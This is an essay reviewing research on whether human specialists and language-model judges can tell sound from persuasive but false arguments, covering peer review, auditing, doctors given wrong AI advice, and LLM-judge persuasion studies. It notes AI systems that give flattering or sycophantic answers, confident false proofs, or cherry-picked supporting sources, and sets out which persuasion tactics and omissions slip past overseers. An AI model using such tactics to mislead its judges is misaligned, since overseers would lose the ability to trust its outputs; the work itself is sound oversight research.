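The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks results like these give a misleading picture. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that communication could not have evolved if listeners had been easy to exploit, because they would have done better to stop listening. People therefore have what he calls open vigilance, which means they compare claims with what they already believe, weigh the reasons offered and keep track of who has been reliable. In his view, people reject good information more often than they accept bad information.

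Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that contact from a campaign has, on average, no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. This is evidence that voters resist persuasion, but it doesn't show that they can tell true claims from false ones, because people who ignored every campaign would produce the same result.

Experiments in which people evaluate reasons give better support for vigilance. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved logic problems and justified their answers. Later they saw one of their own justifications presented as someone else's. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when its conclusion was wrong. People can evidently find flaws in other people's arguments that they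 overlook in their own.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how well 195 American adults could tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. The participants solved some school mathematics problems, getting 80.8% right, and graded written solutions to others. They accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions and 25.5% of those that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. These two acceptance rates give a *d′* of about 1.6, compared with 0.2 for detecting lies.

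The two figures come from very different tasks, but the size of the gap supports Mercier's emphasis on reasons. Readers can check a written solution using what is on the page, but they can learn almost nothing from a stranger's manner. Even so, participants did little better than guessing when a solution left out a necessary step. They were better at noticing errors than omissions, and many misleading arguments also rely on omissions.

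Mercier's three forms of vigilance each depend on certain conditions. Comparing a claim with existing beliefs requires relevant knowledge, and tracking reliability requires feedback, as Jones and colleagues' experiments showed. Weighing reasons is the most promising of the three for an overseer, if the flaw is in the reasoning and not in a premise the listener can't check.

### Which conditions an overseer can arrange

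An organisation that employs judges can create several of the conditions under which competence helps. It can reward correct verdicts and avoid questions that touch the judges' values or politics. It can ask for a verdict on each claim as it appears, so that judges use what they know. It can also give judges evidence and teach them to get a speaker's full account before revealing that evidence. There is less support for selecting people who score well on reasoning tests once a persuasive speaker is involved, and none for selecting people who say they are knowledgeable.

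A judge can still accept a false conclusion if it follows logically from plausible premises that the judge cannot check. Careful judges reject many of the clumsier arguments, so a speaker who drafts many and keeps those that work will end up with more that rely on such premises. The judge then needs to know enough about the subject to recognise a false premise, or have some way to look it up.

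## Specialists misled in their own field

Specialists know many of the premises that a layperson has to take on trust, so they should be hard to mislead in their own field. If expertise makes judges capable enough for persuasiveness to track truth, experienced specialists should accept few falsehoods there, however well presented.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings, some good and some bad. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each explanation also included details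 about brain scans and frontal lobe circuits that explained nothing.

The readers were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, repeated the test with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to neuroscience lecturer or professor. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise. In the fitted model, this effect disappeared slightly above the level of a natural science degree and reversed among people with doctorates in neuroscience.

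Expertise removed the appeal of a misleading cue, but it did not clearly make people better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 across all participants, and some experienced academics gave a 2 or a 3 to mere restatements. A small improvement could have gone undetected, since only 84 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Väth and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap.

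Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tried something similar with mathematics. He asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two published abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology, from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, had an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in this context.

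| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Change in rating from the meaningless equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3, not significant |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0, not significant |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The equation impressed the readers from the humanities and social science, even though they were closest to the subject of the abstracts. The effect was also at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Knowing enough to check the added sentence seems to have helped readers, although Eriksson notes that the groups may have differed in other ways. Even the mathematically trained readers did not clearly rate an abstract lower for containing nonsense.

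### Errors planted in research papers

Peer reviewers are specialists whom journals ask to find faults in papers, and researchers have tested them by inserting faults deliberately. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to this number.

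Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. One reviewer in a *BMJ* test later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that he had listed three fatal flaws, judged the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. But many reviewers missed serious problems. Fewer than 40% of those who did not reject a paper reported that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with over 60% of those who rejected it.

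Reviewers are also more likely to miss every error in a paper when there are fewer to find. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. If a paper has nine errors, 96% of reviewers will find at least one. If it has only one, 70% will miss it, and three reviewers will all miss it 34% of the time. A persuasive writer arguing for a false conclusion would therefore try to remove every error except the one the conclusion depends on.

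Training has helped only a little. In a 2004 trial at the *BMJ*, trained reviewers reported more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary on a site run by the publishing non-profit ASAPbio. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The *BMJ* trials used only papers with planted errors, so they cannot show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, though with wide uncertainty.

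Senior researchers are not clearly better reviewers. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, analysed 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted better reviews. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites contrary evidence that reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology receive higher ratings. Editors gave the ratings in both cases, and they may rate a clear and courteous report highly even if it misses a fatal error.

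### Auditors and manipulated accounts

Auditors looking for fraud have a harder task than experts looking for an error planted by a researcher, because managers who manipulate their accounts know roughly what auditors look for. In *Detecting Deception* (2001), Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases based on real companies. The partners did not know that all four companies had committed fraud.

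Many of the partners missed the manipulations, but a few consistently detected them. All were senior, so rank cannot explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues attributed success to simple rules for interpreting an inconsistency in light of what managers might want to achieve. For instance, if a company's unsold stock has grown unexpectedly, an auditor can ask whether someone has overstated it to raise reported profit.

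Auditors get little practice at detecting fraud because they seldom encounter it. If one set of accounts in 100 is fraudulent, and an auditor becomes suspicious of 80% of fraudulent accounts and 10% of honest ones, only about 7% of the auditor's suspicions will be correct. An auditor who learns from this experience may reasonably become less suspicious, and so let more fraud through.

A list of warning signs does not necessarily keep specialists from being misled. Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, found that auditors who used such a list considered more of the signs but assessed a fraudulent case less accurately than auditors without it. Managers can also learn what is on the list.

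Most detected fraud is discovered in other ways. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that tips exposed 43% of the cases in its survey and external audits only 3%. The comparison is unfair to auditors, since many of the cases were thefts too small for auditors to look for. But it fits the opponent version of the assumption, because a colleague who knows about the fraud can point an investigator to evidence that a careful outsider would probably miss.

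### Scientists deceived by conjurors

Knowing a subject is different from knowing how people cheat. The conjuror James Randi set out to demonstrate this in Project Alpha, which he described in *The Project Alpha Experiment* (1983). In 1979 a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, directed by the physicist Peter Phillips, began to look for people with psychic powers. Randi sent in two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, who pretended to have such powers. He told them to confess if anyone asked whether they were using tricks.

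The young men used simple methods. In one test, the researchers measured spoons, labelled them with paper tags and later measured them again to see whether they had bent. The young men swapped the tags. Because the spoons differed slightly to begin with, the second measurements seemed to show that they had changed shape. A physicist who can measure spoons very accurately may still not think to check whether someone has swapped the tags.

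Randi had written to Phillips beforehand, listing precautions and offering to help. According to Randi, the powers largely disappeared when the laboratory tightened its controls in 1981. The researchers were evidently skilled enough to run a sound test once they took trickery seriously.

The case shows that trained scientists can fail in this way, but not how often they do. Randi chose the laboratory, and a laboratory that looks for psychic powers may attract unusually receptive researchers. He also had no comparison group, either of conjurors or of physicists who had received his advice from the start.

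Academic hoaxes have the same weakness. In 1996, the editors of the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published a deliberately nonsensical paper about physics and philosophy by the physicist Alan Sokal. Eriksson takes this to show that experienced readers of research do not necessarily object to nonsense. But a single acceptance is not enough to estimate how often the editors accepted unsound papers or how often they accepted sound ones, and *d′* requires both rates. It also cannot show that editors in other fields would have done better. The editors were not physicists, so Sokal's success is weak evidence about how specialists judge claims they can check.

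Submitting to more journals would give an acceptance rate but still no comparison. Bohannon (2013), in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, sent versions of a flawed paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals. Of these, 157 accepted it and 98 rejected it. About 60% of these decisions showed no sign of peer review, so in many cases the paper may have persuaded no specialist, because none had read it.

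### Doctors given wrong advice by AI

Medicine allows a more direct test, because researchers can give the same wrong advice to doctors at different stages of their careers. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

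| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, experience prevented many errors, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. If there is a threshold of competence for this task, most of the very experienced radiologists were below it.

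Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a sharper difference among 20 doctors training in radiology. The doctors read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. The researchers had made half of the estimates wrong.

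Early-stage residents recommended the right action in 77.3% of cases with correct estimates and 45.3% of cases with wrong ones. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. On a 1-to-5 scale, the typical confidence rating for a wrong estimate was 3 in the early-stage group and 1 in the advanced group.

Surprisingly, advanced trainees resisted bad advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did. This may be because the residents worked from written findings, which they could compare with the estimate, while the radiologists had to interpret images. The radiologists had also seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas residents who could recognise the wrong estimates would soon have had reason to distrust the rest. With only ten residents in each group, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

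Residents who recognised the right answer did not always act on it. When the estimate was wrong but they had still chosen the correct BI-RADS category, 19.4% of their recommendations about what to do next followed the estimate.

### Explanations and citations

When an AI system explains its answer instead of only stating a number, specialists have more to check, but laypeople also have more reason to believe it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Among laypeople, explanations written by a language model produced the largest improvement in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest decline when it was wrong, about 21%. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.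 Medical students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than the physicians did.

Citations were more dangerous for doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table covers the questions that only the physician or only the AI initially answered correctly.

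| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong: abandoned the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

If we count changing an answer as accepting the AI's, *d′* was about 1.0 when the sources seemed not to support the AI and about 0.3 when they did. Apparent support made the physicians more willing to accept any answer and probably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. These figures are rough because the right-hand column covers only 48 decisions. The physicians also decided for themselves whether the sources supported the AI, so those already inclined to believe it may have been more likely to see support.

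Relying on the sources was reasonable. When most of the physicians who judged a question thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But a system trained to win approval could learn to choose sources that appear to support whatever answer it gives, and apparent support would then be much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

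### Resistance that is only reluctance

Senior doctors may reject bad advice because they recognise the error or because they dislike taking advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images with the help of an AI system. When the system disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its advice 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%.

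However, the system was usually right. The diagnoses clinicians accepted from it were correct 96% of the time, whereas professors who rejected its advice reached the right diagnosis in only 11 of 26 cases. Their reluctance would have protected them from a poor adviser, but here it led them to reject correct diagnoses. The primary care physicians in the skin experiment may also have resisted bad advice partly out of caution.

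Doctors may also agree with a wrong AI without having been persuaded by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians' diagnoses matched the system's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases when they could see it and in 19 of 47 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors and AI systems make some of the same mistakes, and these are especially difficult for a human judge to catch.

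### When expertise protects

Expertise is most useful when specialists can check the content itself, as mathematicians can in principle check every step of a proof. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded language models' solutions to research-level problems and judged that 10% contained fundamental misunderstandings. The models almost never reported being stuck and instead produced convincing but incorrect proofs. The mathematicians evidently caught many of these errors, but the benchmark doesn't report what share they missed.

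Later models have done much better. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced that August, and found no surviving confirmed substantive error in any principal result. Because the assessments varied in depth, the audit recommends combining human reading with formal checking, in which a computer verifies each step. The fluency of an argument has no effect on formal checking, but a person must still check that the formal statement means what it should.

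Specialists also need time to check work. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that mathematicians' intuitions about which human-written papers are reliable don't help with 100 papers a day from a single AI system. If a thorough check takes one specialist a week, keeping up would require 700 specialists. In medicine, people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026).

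The order in which specialists work matters, as well as the time they have. Xu and colleagues found that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgment, especially if a language model had written an explanation for it. An overseer can avoid this by asking specialists to record an answer first. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did record an answer first, and they still abandoned many right answers when the sources seemed to support a wrong one.

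General warnings about AI seem less useful than a reason to doubt a particular answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. When three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, the physicians' diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than when none did.

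A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave some of its 72 physicians more specific warnings. This group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The warnings depended on the other models detecting the errors, so they would give little protection against a mistake that all the models shared.

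Specialists learn about these errors from experience only if they get feedback. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argued that experts develop reliable intuitions only where the environment is regular and they can learn from the results of their judgments. A radiologist who sees biopsy results can learn which shadows were cancer, whereas a peer reviewer rarely finds out which errors they missed. Even good feedback teaches specialists only about the errors they have encountered. A speaker who searches for arguments that specialists accept will favour those with unfamiliar errors, so a specialist's record on ordinary cases may greatly overstate how well they would judge that speaker's arguments.

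## Language-model judges shown arguments for wrong answers

In experiments on specialists, it is hard to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the answer it supports, because a doctor who has already seen a case cannot judge it afresh. A language model starts each new conversation without any memory of the last, so researchers can show it the same answer repeatedly and change only the argument that comes with it. They can also run the same test on models of very different ability.

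### One answer, six presentations

Cai and colleagues used 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of them and got 96 wrong. It then wrote an explanation of 80 to 100 words for every answer, right or wrong. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

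Plain explanations were justifications written after the answer, while step-by-step explanations were the reasoning that had produced it. Each persuasive explanation used one of 41 techniques, such as citing experts or making threats. For comparison, some answers came with uninformative text that would fit any image, or with reasoning copied from a different question in the same field. The table shows averages for the 14 judges. A fall in *c* means the judges became more willing to accept answers.

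| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in threshold (*c*) | Change in discrimination (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| From another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

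Explanations raised judges' acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so they did not clearly change how well judges told the two apart. Judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 19 points without explanations and by 17 points with plain ones.

Judges shown explanations reversed firm verdicts as well as hesitant ones. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with empty text.

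The judges became more lenient only when the text supported the particular answer they were judging. In the last two rows of the table, empty text made them slightly stricter, and reasoning from another question made them reject more than half of the right answers, so extra text alone does not explain the leniency.

Three language models rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques was, meaning how far it went beyond describing the evidence. Their ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, the most rhetorical, reduced it by 15.2 points, and packing in information, the least rhetorical, reduced it by 14.4. A filter that removed manipulative language would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

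### Do stronger judges resist?

The eight judges that were open models, which anyone can download, rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when an explanation was attached. The rejection rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and rose for the other two. The next table shows how eight of the judges responded to plain explanations, with *d′* calculated from their rejection rates. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

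| Judge | Questions it answers correctly itself | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, plain explanation | *d′* without | *d′* with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 61.5% | 67.7% | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 40.6% | 33.0% | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 17.7% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
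| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.2% | 28.1% | 38.5% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| InternVL3.5-14B (open) | 50.0% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 50.0% | 43.8% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (open) | 49.4% | 66.7% | 27.1% | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Stronger judges generally did better, with several exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini lost only 4 points because it already accepted 82% of the wrong answers without an explanation. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, lost about the same amount. Larger Qwen models lost less than smaller ones (40, 23 and 18 points for the 2B, 8B and 32B versions), but the 12B version of Google's Gemma 3 lost 25 points and the 4B version only 17.

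A judge's own accuracy on the questions only weakly predicted how well it resisted arguments for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly and still lost 8 points. Across all 14 judges, the correlation between accuracy and points lost to plain explanations was about −0.39, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

The two judges that rejected more wrong answers seem to have done so for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to plausible explanations much as it did to empty text, which contains no reasons, so it probably judged the answer and largely ignored the argument. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but more than half of that gain also appeared with empty text. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 32% of the wrong answers that came with a plain explanation.

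A further test, about objects in everyday photographs, separated strong and weak judges more clearly. Plain explanations lowered the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna by at most 4.2 points each, and those of the open models by 20.3 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only 9% of the wrong answers in this test. Across 12 judges, the average rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 57.5% with a plain explanation. It fell further, to 50.3%, when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, although the box showed only where the object was and not whether it was the right one.

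### Knowing the answer and having time to think

Most of these questions were hard for the judges, who may have accepted explanations because they had no better way to assess the answers. Cai and colleagues therefore included 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of these answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Knowing the subject made them much less likely to accept wrong answers, but persuasive explanations still reduced the odds of rejection by about a third, not much less than the two-fifths on the harder questions.

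Every judge ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and judges that reasoned at length might have caught many more of the wrong answers. The researchers had removed any question that GPT-5.4 failed when it could reason at length, but with its reasoning turned off, the same model answered only 58.9% of the main set correctly.

However, asking weaker models to think does not stop explanations from misleading them. When six open models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, they rated wrong answers shown without explanations at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 when they did not reason first. Adding explanations raised the ratings by another 0.10 to 0.12.

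### Flattery, authority and the order of answers

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion unrelated to the answer. Fourteen judges scored mathematical solutions containing deliberate errors from 0 to 5. The researchers then added a persuasive sentence, such as flattery or a claim that an expert had approved the solution. The most effective sentences appealed to consistency, such as telling the judge that the method "reflects reasoning you've consistently supported". In detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, these appeals raised the average score in 22 of 24 cases, by 3.6% where they worked. Appeals to pity raised it in only seven.

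Hwang and colleagues conclude that a judge's size does little to protect it from persuasion. More of the techniques worked on the 70B version of Meta's Llama 3.1 than on the 8B version, and more worked on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. But their detailed results are more favourable to strong judges. Across 42 combinations of technique and problem set, persuasion raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores in nearly all, Qwen2.5-72B's in 30 and GPT-4o's in 14. It lowered GPT-4o's scores in the other 28, including every case where the technique was to claim that most people agreed with the solution.

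Judges also differed more in general leniency than in their response to persuasion. On one set of problems, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions an average score of 4.20 and GPT-4o gave them 2.92, while the most effective persuasion technique raised GPT-3.5's average by only 0.25. Because every solution was wrong, judges that resisted persuasion may just have been harsher, a possibility the *BMJ* trials also left open.

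Other researchers have found a clearer benefit from size. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on models making legal decisions, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

Judges can be influenced by factors other than persuasion, such as the order in which they see the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare pairs of answers in both orders. If a judge prefers a different answer when the order changes, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs in one test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The best of the 13 judges in the main evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

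In the difficult cases, judges compared answers written by the same model, which tend to be close in quality. They were about three times as inconsistent on these as on answers from models of varying ability. People were inconsistent too, on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

### Resistance and stubbornness

A judge that never changed its answer would resist every false argument, but it would also reject every valid correction. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measured both resistance to false arguments and acceptance of valid corrections in nine models. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question. If it was right, it received three successive appeals for a plausible wrong answer, and if it was wrong, three for the right one. The table shows results for five of the models on exam questions in subjects such as law and health. In the last column,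 switching to a right answer counts as a correct acceptance and switching to a wrong one counts as a false acceptance.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 96.4% | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 89.7% | 97.6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 67.8% | 85.0% | 0.57 |
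| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.41 |

GPT-4o abandoned fewer right answers than GPT-4o mini, but it also rejected more corrections, and its *d′* was slightly lower. Its greater resistance therefore came from a higher threshold for switching answers, not from better discrimination. Llama-3.1-8B switched almost every time, whichever answer the appeals supported.

Tan and colleagues warn that newer open models are becoming more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, abandoned many more right answers than its predecessor, Qwen2-7B. But it also accepted more corrections, and it was no worse at telling corrections from misleading arguments. As with the judges in the image experiment, the main change was in how readily it accepted arguments.

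These values of *d′* may overstate how well the models recognised good arguments. The models received false arguments only on questions they had answered correctly, and true ones only on questions they had answered incorrectly. A model that was less likely to change its right answers than its wrong ones would therefore appear to recognise good arguments, even if their content had no effect on it.

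Experiments that measure only one kind of error are therefore hard to interpret. University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes a test of seven older models in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. Four of the models corrected all their errors when they had a second chance. However, a model that changes every answer when questioned would also correct many of its errors, and it would abandon its right answers too.

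The Arizona researchers rated DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that they could not interpret reliably. Two other findings are more informative. All seven models were easier to mislead on obscure topics, which suggests that knowledge helps models resist being misled. And some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so their final verdicts depended partly on when the conversation stopped.

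Few tests examine both conviction, which means keeping a right answer under pressure, and flexibility. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) examines both in medical conversations.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A judge that can solve a problem can catch a false answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. Sun and colleagues designed their test so that this check wouldn't help. They asked nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, as well as the 195 people described earlier, to grade solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning.

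The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves and identified at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse when the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw in 25.2% of these solutions, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4%. People detected flaws in 74.5% of solutions, although on easier problems. The models usually identified circular arguments, but all of them did poorly when a solution left out an essential step.

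In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution gave the correct number of trucks, 20, but justified it with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of calculating it. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had never written.

Sun and colleagues attribute such mistakes to answer confirmation bias, in which a model works out the answer, finds that it matches the solution's answer, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the reasoning. They tested this on solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted, replacing the internal signals produced by the right answer with those produced by a wrong one. The reasoning stayed the same, but the models changed their verdicts in 52% to 86% of cases.

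These solutions all had true conclusions, so the results don't show that strong judges accept falsehoods. They show that a judge may score well at detecting wrong answers because it can produce the right ones. It can't do that on problems it can't solve, where it would have to check the argument itself. Newer models are getting better at checking arguments too. Claude Fable 5 accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, which puts its *d′* at 2.3 or more, compared with about 1.6 for people.

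### What helps

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions on ten judges who saw persuasive explanations. Without any addition, these judges rejected 24.4% of the wrong answers and 11.3% of the right ones. Telling them to be conservative raised these figures to 30.4% and 14.3%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised them to 27.5% and 13.3%. Both instructions made the judges stricter, but neither did much to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The first raised *d′*, a measure of that ability, only from about 0.52 to 0.55, and the second left it unchanged.

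The other additions, two kinds of warning and a request to summarise the explanation first, made little difference on average. Results also varied between models. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5% but slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's. Hwang and colleagues also found that a warning to ignore persuasion worked against some techniques but not others. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge used the persuasive language in its own justification.

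Feng and colleagues had more success by having judges write their own grading criteria before comparing answers. This reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16.1%, though a judge can still choose the same wrong answer in both orders. Panels of models improved performance by up to 15%, while deeper reasoning helped only slightly.

Training can change a judge more than instructions can. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. The better response rejected misleading appeals in some pairs and accepted valid corrections in others. On safety questions, the model's accuracy after misleading appeals rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, and it remained open to correction. Training only on resisting misleading appeals did not achieve both. However, the training and test appeals used the same seven approaches, so the result doesn't show how the model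 would respond to a speaker who searched for new ones.

An answer key helps even small models. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 16 open models of up to 14B parameters the correct answer to each question and asked them whether another model's solution was right. The 4B version of Qwen3 judged correctly 87.6% of the time, close to the 14B version's 89.5%, but the 0.6B version managed only 67.9%. Reasoning at length had mixed effects. It raised the 4B model's accuracy on one test of common sense from 71.4% to 94.6%, but on mathematics, 8 of the 13 models tested both ways did better when they gave a verdict immediately.

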